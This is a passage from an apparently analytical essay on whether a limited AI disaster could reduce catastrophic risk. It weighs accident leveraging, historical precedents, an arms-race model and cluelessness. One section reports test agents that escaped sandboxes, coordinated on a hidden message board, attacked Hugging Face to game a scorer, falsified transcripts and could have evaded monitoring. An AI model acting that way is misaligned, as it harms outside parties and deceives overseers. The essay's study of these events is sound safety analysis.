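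The scenario is coherent, but its conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the technology that saved the city contributes nothing to safety in 2040, although engineers might have learned a good deal from using it for ten years. The second is that governments ignore an AI that nearly destroyed a city. This is a surprising assumption, because Cappelen and his co-authors say elsewhere in the paper that a near accident might be enough to bring about a ban.

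They conclude from the scenario that much AI safety research has a "hidden opportunity cost", because researchers who prevent an accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed it. The size of this loss depends on how likely accidents are to produce bans and on how much humanity's survival depends on a ban. It must be weighed against the harm the accident would have done and the benefits people would get from AI while a ban was delayed.

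The size of the accident matters too. A small one is fairly likely to happen but unlikely to persuade the world to stop. One that killed half of humanity would presumably persuade the survivors, but is much less likely to happen. The climbing argument implies that the earliest and smallest failure is the best one to have, but a campaigner for a ban needs one large enough to alarm people.

The paper's method of estimating the risk gives some idea of how much a ban would help. It treats the four ways of surviving as layers of protection and multiplies together the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. If losing the city raised the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall to 5%. That would save 100 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, far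 more than live in a small city.

But the risk would fall by the same amount if safety work raised the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 60%. Cappelen and his co-authors say that anyone relying on oversight should try very hard to prevent accidents. So on these figures, the safety technology in the Crucial Scenario would be worth using if it improved the prospects of oversight as much as losing the city would have improved the prospects of a ban.

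### Leveraging accidents instead of preventing them

Most AI safety research aims to stop accidents from happening, an approach Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call *accident prevention*. They recommend that people who put their hopes in a ban try *accident leveraging*, which means using past accidents and near misses to get one.

Sterri and Skjelbred say the idea is new in discussions of existential risk from AI but familiar to social movements. Socialists have argued over whether modest reforms would pacify workers who might otherwise demand a new system. Opponents of animal farming face a similar choice about welfare reforms, which reduce suffering now but may make the practice look acceptable.

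Leveraging a disaster requires preparation. Elmore argues that people will not recognise a disaster as a warning unless they already have some idea of what it would mean, so campaigners should persuade them now with existing evidence. They can do this without anyone letting an accident happen. If they succeed, a near miss or a laboratory result may also be alarming enough to serve as a warning, which weakens the case for tolerating deaths.

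Vredenburgh doubts that leveraging works for dangers that build up gradually. Before the financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it reached a tipping point. If AI slowly weakens many connected institutions, there may be no accident of a useful size to exploit. After the crisis, central banks began to rely on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks similar monitoring would be important for gradual risks from AI, and it would not require a deadly accident first.

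Leveraging also affects which regulations people should want. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that people who take leveraging seriously "may have reason" to favour liability after an accident over licensing before release, but they do not say that liability is better overall.

They also advise campaigners to blame an accident on the whole AI industry rather than on a few bad actors. Liability makes that harder, because a court decides whether a particular company must pay for a particular harm. Once the company has paid, the public may feel that the matter is closed. Under licensing, if assessors found a dangerous capability before release, campaigners could publicise the finding without waiting for anyone to be hurt, an advantage that the paper does not discuss.

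The paper does not conclude that people should let any given accident happen. Preventing one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it will certainly avoid the harm that the accident would have caused.

### When an early failure saves lives

A simple calculation can test both the climbing argument and the Crucial Scenario. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill 10 million. Safety work can prevent the early failure. Let *t* be the chance that the early failure, if it happens, prevents the later one by teaching engineers or alarming governments. Let *u* be the chance that the safety work prevents the later one.

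If the early failure happens, expected deaths are 10,000 + (1 − t) × 10 million. If the safety work prevents it, they are (1 − u) × 10 million. Letting the early failure happen is therefore better only if

t − u > 10,000 ÷ 10 million = 0.001

The early failure's chance of averting the later one must exceed the safety work's chance of doing so by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The table shows expected deaths for several values.

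| Chance that the early failure averts the later one (t) | Chance that safety work does (u) | Expected deaths if the early failure happens | Expected deaths if safety work prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 10,010,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 30% | 20% | 7,010,000 | 8,000,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 7,010,000 | 7,000,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 8,010,000 | 7,000,000 |

The top row matches the climber's story, in which a low fall ends the climb and chalk cannot prevent a fall. The second row matches the terrorist's plan, in which nothing can stop the later disaster, so the better choice is to prevent the early one. The stories lead to opposite advice because t has a different value in each. Neither story is a reason to think its value is right for AI.

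The early deaths barely affect the result unless t and u are almost equal. If the later failure would kill all 8 billion people, the required difference between t and u shrinks to 1.25 in a million. So the argument depends on whether people learn more or take more warning from disasters than from safety work. This is true even if the safety work might fail to prevent the early failure, because the disaster would then happen anyway and people could learn from it just as they would have without the safety work.

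The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defends the same kind of comparison in a related dispute. Inchul Yum argued that aligning AI systems would probably make the world less safe, since malicious people could control them more easily. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that one must compare the chance of a safe outcome with and without alignment work. Yum listed harms such as cyberattacks, many of which might happen either way, and left out the catastrophe that alignment work is meant to prevent. Someone who counts only the first failure makes a similar omission.

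There are reasons to think that u is not negligible. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that preventing minor accidents also gives people insight into preventing catastrophic ones. Safety work can produce warnings too. A reader of a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought worried that one proposal would remove warning shots by giving weaker AI systems a reason not to rebel. The reply was that an AI offering compelling evidence, in exchange for payment, that it or other systems were misaligned would have a similar effect without the damage.

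*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) says that many researchers nevertheless expect costly regulation to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. It argues that this does not weaken the case for prevention. The aim should be to have as few such shocks as possible, to learn as much as possible from those that occur, and to learn without them where possible. Someone who follows this advice does not have to choose between t and u in advance, because a society can try to prevent every accident and still make full use of the ones it fails to prevent.

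The calculation leaves out one of the climbing argument's main concerns, that safety work might make the later failure larger. Suppose a safeguard attracts so much investment that the later failure would kill 20 million people instead of 10 million, and the early failure has no chance of averting the later one. The safeguard would then need about a 50% chance of averting the later failure to be worth having. But the extra 10 million deaths would come from the growth in AI's power that followed the safeguard. If governments could limit that growth, they could keep the safeguard and avoid both the early deaths and the larger failure.

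## Evidence on whether limited disasters lower catastrophic risk

There is little direct evidence on how likely an early AI failure is to prevent a worse one, because no AI accident on the scale of the running case has happened yet. But both routes depend on several steps succeeding in turn, and other industries offer evidence about most of these steps, as does a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

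The learning route requires engineers to notice a failure, understand it and fix it, and the fault has to be of the same kind as the one that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. The political route requires people to blame AI for the disaster and governments to respond with restraint rather than a race, and the restraint has to come in time. Either route fails if any one of its steps fails. If each of the four steps in learning had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole route would work only 24% of the time.

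### How well organisations learn from failure

The best-known evidence that organisations learn from failure comes from rocket launches. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They modelled how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Knowledge gained from failure also lasted longer. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations still had 89% of it one year later, compared with 34% of the knowledge they gained from success.

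The loss of the space shuttle Columbia prompted a far more thorough investigation than an earlier near miss. In 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch but landed safely, and NASA barely investigated. The next year the same fault destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

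However, the statistics may exaggerate how much organisations learned. The usual method predicts an organisation's next result from the number of its past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method can indicate learning even in random data. In one test, each of 1,000 simulated events had a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results, yet the method indicated that past failures made the next one significantly less likely.

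Part of the problem comes from how successes and failures are counted. If one groups the events by the number of earlier failures, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes ending in a failure, so the failure always comes after the largest number of successes in its group. Under this method, that pattern makes past successes appear to raise the chance of failure and past failures appear to lower it.

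*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use this method. However, it does not reanalyse their data, and extra controls can reduce the problem. The paper also applies a sounder method to liver transplants, which looks at the next few operations after a failed one. It finds no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely.

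Even taken at face value, the rocket study gives little support for releasing an AI system that kills people. Most of the rockets carried satellites, so most of the failures destroyed equipment and killed nobody. The organisations seem to have learned from failures they could not deny, and an AI developer can have such a failure in a test.

### Near misses

A harmless failure is useful only if people treat it as a failure, and often they don't. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though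 they had not necessarily concluded that the odds of failure were lower.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but fewer if they see it as a disaster that almost occurred (Schneier on Security, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015).

The nuclear industry missed a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed it warned colleagues that the same mistake could be serious at full power, but the warning never reached the operators of similar reactors. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile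 Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted.

This research gives the staff who favour the release one of their better arguments, because 1,000 deaths would be much harder to dismiss than a close call. But it also points to a danger they may overlook, which is that people could feel safer after the disaster than they did before. Such a disaster is still a near miss compared with the end of humanity, and people may decide that AI has done its worst and civilisation has coped.

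### Finding the fault, and finding the right one

In 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA concluded that the fire probably resulted from damaged wiring close to a leaky coolant line, in a cabin that contained flammable materials and pure oxygen. NASA changed its methods, and six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the Moon did so.

*Will there be warning shots?* uses this example to argue that AI companies are in a much worse position to learn. NASA's engineers understood every component of their spacecraft, whereas AI developers train a model without designing its inner workings. When the model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, and may never find out what caused it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases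 of psychosis and suicide.

Correctly identifying the cause of a limited disaster might not help prevent failures in more capable systems. When a weak system misbehaves, people can usually see it and stop it. A much more capable system might understand that it was being watched and behave well until people could no longer stop it. Engineers might therefore fix every visible fault in the weak system and learn nothing about the stronger one. They could even teach the stronger system which behaviour to hide.

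This objection is serious, but some lessons can still carry over to new models, because developers build them with many of the same methods as old ones and run them on much of the same infrastructure. If a training process rewards cheating in one model, it will probably reward cheating in the next. A lesson about that process could therefore remain useful even if the next model fails in different ways. Learning from limited disasters is most plausible for faults of this kind, and least plausible for dangers that appear only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

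### When disasters restrain a technology

A disaster can lead governments to restrain AI only if it happens while they can still act. It also has to shock people, so it should be sudden, vivid and worse than they expected. If the damage grows slowly, people may get used to it. They also need to see that AI was responsible, and to turn against AI development instead of demanding more AI to protect themselves. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready, because governments in a crisis often adopt whatever policy is available.

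Public alarm about a cyberattack can have little to do with its technical severity. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

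If AI carried out a cyberattack, its makers could argue that AI is also needed for defence. After attackers used Anthropic's Claude model in 2025 to carry out most of a hacking campaign, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. An engineered pandemic could be even less useful to campaigners for AI regulation, because investigators might never discover that AI had helped to design the pathogen, and people would want AI to help find a vaccine.

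Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that accidents held back, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite American reactor building as a precedent. Reactor building in the United States began to decline before the Three Mile Island accident, which is popularly said to have ended it. Orders for new reactors peaked in 1973. Demand for electricity then grew more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing became more expensive, so they cancelled about 40 planned reactors before the accident. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

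After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 that year to 112 in 1990. But the accident also led regulators to demand costly changes, and public opposition grew. Utilities cancelled another 51 reactors between 1980 and 1984 and ordered no new ones until the 2000s. The industry's decline had begun before the accident, which probably deepened and prolonged it.

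It did so without any deaths that researchers could detect. This is some evidence that a near miss could restrain AI, contrary to the staff who think they need 1,000 victims.

The restraint may also have increased the total harm. *Our World in Data*, a research website, estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and that nuclear power causes far less than one, even including Chernobyl. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so using coal in place of one cancelled reactor would kill about 200 people a year. Five such replacements would kill as many people every year as the release in the running case. The actual death toll in the United States was probably lower, because its coal plants are cleaner than the world average and slower growth in demand made some of the cancelled reactors unnecessary.

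Fear after an accident does not depend on whether the alternative is safer. People restrained nuclear power because an accident had frightened them, although the alternative was deadlier. After an AI disaster, they might restrict the product that caused it and leave the more dangerous research alone. A supporter of the political route can reply that AI differs from nuclear power, because almost any substitute is safer if AI really has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That may be right, but it does not ensure that frightened people would restrict the most dangerous work.

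Chernobyl had greater effects than Three Mile Island, but the effects varied by country. The explosion in 1986 and the radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 people within months, and a group of United Nations agencies and governments later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990, but France continued to build new ones. The Soviet Union modified its other reactors of the same design and kept them running, and the last one at Chernobyl operated until 2000. Within five months of the explosion, governments had agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors.

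The *Hindenburg* disaster comes closer to a case of complete abandonment. The airship caught fire as it arrived in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and passenger airships never recovered. Deadlier crashes, such as that of the American navy's airship *Akron*, which killed 73 people in 1933, had not had that effect. The *Hindenburg* fire was far more vivid because news cameras filmed it. It also happened when aeroplanes were about to take over long-distance travel, so people lost little by giving up airships. AI has no obvious substitute, and any country that gave it up would worry about rivals that did not.

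COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments did surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. Before it began, some experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or more transmissible. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance that one did should have been enough for a ban on the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, such research continued with few restrictions around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The issue had also become more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

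Governments sometimes respond strongly to a disaster but act against the wrong target. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Prepared campaigners might similarly use a minor AI accident to secure a ban on superintelligence. Other groups will also have prepared, including companies that want fewer restrictions and generals who want better weapons.

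### How a warning could speed up the race

A disaster might convince governments that AI is dangerous without convincing them to stop. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Whoever deploys it first wins nearly everything if the system is safe, but both sides suffer the same ruin if it is unsafe.

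Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of ruin to each side, and π the probability that the system is safe. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

payoff from going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from letting the rival go first = −(1 − π)D

The harm from ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, however severe the ruin. For some values of the prize, each side will deploy even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as D increases.

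A limited disaster that only persuaded the rivals to expect a worse ruin would therefore not slow them down. It could make them hurry. Suppose each side believes that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Letting the rival go first then means accepting a greater risk of ruin, and the worse the ruin, the stronger the reason to get there first. The prize at which a rival will deploy falls to

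(I − D × (π for its own system − π for the rival's)) ÷ π for its own system

The table gives examples in which deploying costs 1 unit. A lower threshold means an earlier deployment.

| What the rivals learn from the disaster | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin would cost 8 units, not 2; both systems have a 50% chance of being safe | 2 | 2 |
| Ruin would cost 8 units, not 2; each side gives its own system a 60% chance and its rival's 50% | 1.33 | 0.33 |
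| Both systems have a 25% chance of being safe, not 50%; the cost of ruin is unchanged | 2 | 4 |

The threshold doubles in the last row, which matters because Tan treats a warning as news about how bad ruin would be. A disaster might instead convince both sides that their systems are less likely to work safely. They would then see less chance of winning a usable prize, which would give them a reason to wait. The model supports pessimism about warnings only if people learn about the severity of ruin and not about the chance that their systems will work safely.

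The model also leaves out the outcome that campaigners for a ban want, in which neither side deploys. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way. The political route therefore depends on a disaster being able to return the rivals to that earlier choice.

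Tan thinks a warning could work if it led regulators to change the payoffs. They could make a developer deposit money that it would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate, or make the winner share the prize. In the model, an equal split removes the incentive to go first. A deposit large enough to solve the problem fully would be twice what each side would lose in ruin, which nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help. Because the developer would forfeit the deposit even if no harm followed, the scheme is more like licensing than liability after an accident.

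### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent test of both routes is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had set up a shared message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

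Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. Some recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined in anyway, while others refused.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents overloaded the software service they were using to communicate, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. By July 8 the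 agents had a new board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The people who handled the July failure did not know what the other team had seen in May, just as information at Davis-Besse did not reach those who needed it. The earlier episodes had also done little visible damage, and Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that this makes people more willing to carry on.

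After the break-in, OpenAI learned much about what caused it. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the safeguards from its public products and without the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When OpenAI later tested its current monitors on the incident, it concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

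That diagnosis is more useful than *Will there be warning shots?* would suggest, although OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed. Outsiders have confirmed only part of it. Wijk and his colleagues, working for the evaluation group METR, spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and the agents were often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

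A reader of a forum post about the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to those terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR has since called for fuller inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says investigators would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it. These inquiries could take weeks or months.

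Some of OpenAI's changes plausibly lower the risk of catastrophe. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. It is isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly and training models to stop when a task is impossible. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that might have changed the outcome of the June alert.

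How much these changes help depends on whether an agent can evade them. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, before many of the changes. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) describes one flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this. The agents in the July attack had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and his colleagues evaluated. The falsification was small in scale and meant to fool the scorer, but it could also mislead the people who read the same transcripts.

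This makes the incident more relevant to a catastrophe than its modest damage suggests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents cooperated on a large scale, made long-term plans and tried to cover their tracks, all of which could help AI systems take control of the company that runs them. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months of the incident. Future agents may conceal themselves better, so she doubts there will be another warning this clear. When a reader asked how agents would get from there to taking over the world, Cotra gave an answer that depends on companies and governments handing them more and more work. If she is right, the incident's lessons are relevant to preventing a catastrophe, but there is little time to apply them.

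The political response has been weaker. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some training, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) adds that it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. These restraints were real but voluntary, and OpenAI could end them. By December it had released GPT-6 Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

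Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In November California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, and this one might eventually change how companies test their models. So far, though, the subpoena and the lawsuit have brought scrutiny without limiting what anyone may build.

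Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted it to look. The disclosures show that the problem was not limited to OpenAI, which strengthens the case for industry-wide rules. They do not show that companies ignored the lesson of Hugging Face, because the newly disclosed incidents may have happened earlier.

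Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, so it is not evidence of how governments would respond to 1,000 deaths. They might impose a ban they would never consider after a break-in that killed no one, or they might race harder to develop AI. It is also hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to the incident, since the company was tightening its security partly because of Astra's abilities. But the incident does weaken the argument for allowing the release so that people can learn from it, because OpenAI found faults in its training, monitoring and emergency procedures without anyone dying.

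## How far the expected-value case depends on the premise

The evidence from past disasters is mixed. A frightening accident can slow a technology down, but it can also make people complacent or push rivals to race harder. Anyone who wants to estimate d, the net fall in the probability of catastrophe, therefore has to estimate two effects and subtract one from the other:

d = (chance of a helpful response × risk it removes) − (chance of a harmful response × risk it adds)

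People might respond to the deaths in the running case helpfully, with a ban or a repair that also protects later systems, or harmfully, with an arms race.

### A small difference between two large effects

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the release has a 20% chance of leading to a response that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a 10% chance of leading to one that raises it by 0.2 points. Each effect averages 0.02 points, or 1.6 million of today's 8 billion lives. The two effects cancel in expectation, leaving only the 1,000 deaths from the release.

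The table shows what happens if the chance of a harmful response is one percentage point lower or higher and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of a harmful response | Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives, through the change in risk | Expected lives, after the 1,000 direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | falls by 0.002 points | 160,000 saved | 159,000 saved |
| 10% | stays the same | 0 | 1,000 lost |
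| 11% | rises by 0.002 points | 160,000 lost | 161,000 lost |

Nobody can tell a 9% chance of an arms race from an 11% chance, yet the difference changes the expected value by 320 times the direct harm. The release breaks even when the chance of a harmful response is about 9.994%. If the disaster killed 100,000 people instead of 1,000, the break-even point would be about 9.4%, so the extra deaths affect the result less than a change of one percentage point in the estimated chance of an arms race.

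The verdict therefore depends on whether d is positive or negative, and hardly at all on how many people the disaster kills. This undermines what seemed to be the strongest part of the case for the release, that it had to lower the risk by only 1.25 in 10 million to be justified. If it raised the risk by that amount, it would double the expected deaths. Counting future generations makes the problem worse, because with 10²³ lives at stake, the difference between the 10% row and either of the others is 2 × 10¹⁸ lives.

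The case is this fragile only when the two effects are of similar size. If the chance of a helpful response were 40% and the chance of a harmful one 5%, the release would save 2.4 million lives in expectation, and the chance of a harmful response would have to quadruple before the effects cancelled out. Supporters of the release need evidence that a helpful response is that much more likely than a harmful one.

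Sterri and Skjelbred give a reason to doubt the premise. They say the disaster must be too large for companies to dismiss as a glitch, but not so large that it is too late to control the technology. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the disaster falls in this range, and a 40% chance that a disaster in this range leads to restraint. The chance of a helpful response is then only 20%. The developer cannot choose the size, since the figure of 1,000 deaths is an estimate. Vredenburgh makes a related point about regulators who have moral objections to aiming for an accident. If they can only hope for one severe enough to produce a ban but not to end humanity, survival is largely a matter of luck.

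### Cluelessness

The difficulty of telling whether d is positive is an example of a general problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. In 2000 James Lenman argued that consequentialism cannot guide anyone, because it judges acts by all their effects and people don't know most of those effects. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story that his predecessor saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

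Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, thinks many such cases are harmless. If someone stops to help an old lady across the road, they slightly delay other people, which changes which children those people conceive, and one of the descendants might be a murderous dictator. But walking past her could also lead to a dictator, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. The distant effects cancel in expectation, though probably not in fact, so the choice can depend on the benefit to her. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness.

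In *complex* cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one act will have much better indirect effects, different reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that her distinction works and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

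The release fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness. A ban depends on how voters react to 1,000 deaths, while an arms race depends on how much rival governments trust each other, so the two outcomes do not mirror each other as the two imaginary dictators do. There is no agreed way to weigh the history of airships against a mathematical model of an arms race. The release is also harder to justify than the bed nets, which do a clear good despite their uncertain indirect effects, because it does a clear harm and its whole justification is its uncertain effects.

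One response is to act on a best guess, which Greaves accepts may be correct. A developer who settled on 9% would then go ahead, while one who settled on 11% would not. Greaves also explores an alternative, which represents a person's beliefs by a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support a single figure. Mogensen combines such ranges with the *maximality rule*, which permits an option unless another has a higher expected value on every probability in the range.

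Suppose the evidence only shows that the chance of a harmful response is between 5% and 15%. Through its effect on the risk, the release might then lead to up to 800,000 lives saved in expectation or up to 800,000 lost. Neither releasing the system nor holding it back is better across the whole range, so the maximality rule permits both. Greaves also considers a stricter rule that would permit neither, because it permits an option only if no alternative beats it at any probability in the range.

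The evidence from real disasters narrows the range only a little. It helps most with the learning route, where the Hugging Face break-in suggests that people can learn many of the lessons without anyone dying. On the political route, the precedents conflict, and none is similar enough to an AI disaster to show which response is more likely. The arguments for and against the release are otherwise evenly balanced, and this evidence does not tip them in its favour.

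*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes cluelessness from the ordinary difficulty of a hard question, on which one person has not reached a conclusion but others reasonably might. The release may be a case of ordinary difficulty, since a real AI disaster would show how governments respond. Greaves also observes that people face similarly conflicting evidence when they choose a degree course or a job, and most are not paralysed. But a developer who guesses wrong kills 1,000 people and makes a catastrophe more likely, which is far worse than the few years a student may lose on the wrong course.

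### Whether the certain harm should decide

Supporters of the release can correctly reply that preventing a disaster has uncertain effects too. If the developer holds its system back, the public may remain complacent until a rival releases something worse. Uncertainty about whether d is positive is uncertainty about how the two options compare, so it is not by itself a reason to choose either.

With a range of probabilities, the 1,000 known deaths barely change the comparison. Before counting them, the release might cause 800,000 deaths or prevent 800,000. After counting them, it might cause 801,000 or prevent 799,000, so it is still unclear whether releasing is better. The known deaths would decide the matter if the distant effects cancelled exactly, as they do in the 10% row of the table. They would also decide it if people had to treat a claim as 50% likely whenever the arguments about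 it were inconclusive, but Greaves says that no plausible principle requires this.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn the natural answer into a theory. *Bracketing* means setting aside the people for whom we are clueless about which option is best, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. In their example, a donation could go to a malaria charity, giving 10 units of benefit to a child at risk of the disease, or to a wish-granting charity, giving 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the money goes to the wish charity, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if it goes to the malaria charity. The wish charity is then worth 6 units in expectation, and the malaria charity anywhere from −60 to 15, so the totals do not settle the choice. Bracketing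 sets aside future generations and favors the malaria charity, which gives 10 units of benefit rather than 1.

Bracketing does not rule out the release, even though the victims clearly lose and the effect on everyone else is unclear, because the developer does not know who the victims will be. If all 8 billion people are equally exposed, each has a 1.25 in 10 million chance of dying in the disaster. On the range above, the release also raises or lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by up to 1 in 10,000. The developer is therefore clueless about whether the release is good or bad for any given person, so bracketing sets everyone aside.

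Bracketing does rule out the release if all the victims will come from one city of a million people. Each resident then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the disaster, which is larger than any benefit in the range. Bracketing might also rule out the release when the risk is spread evenly, if one divided the effects by time instead of by person, as Kollin and colleagues allow. The deaths soon after the release would then count, but the unclear effects on later decades would not. It is hard to see why the permissibility of the release should depend on how one divides up its effects.

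Bracketing has other drawbacks. It can rank three options in a circle, so that each is better than the next and the last is better than the first, although Kollin and colleagues argue that this need not lead people into a foolish series of choices. They also think bracketing favours helping people now over trying to improve the far future. Someone who cares about AI catastrophe mainly for the sake of future generations could not consistently use bracketing to argue against the release and ignore it everywhere else.

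Expected value does not imply that the certain harm of a limited disaster should settle whether to accept it. Consequentialists can find better reasons for restraint in how people make and act on estimates of expected value.

### Why a consequentialist might adopt a firm rule

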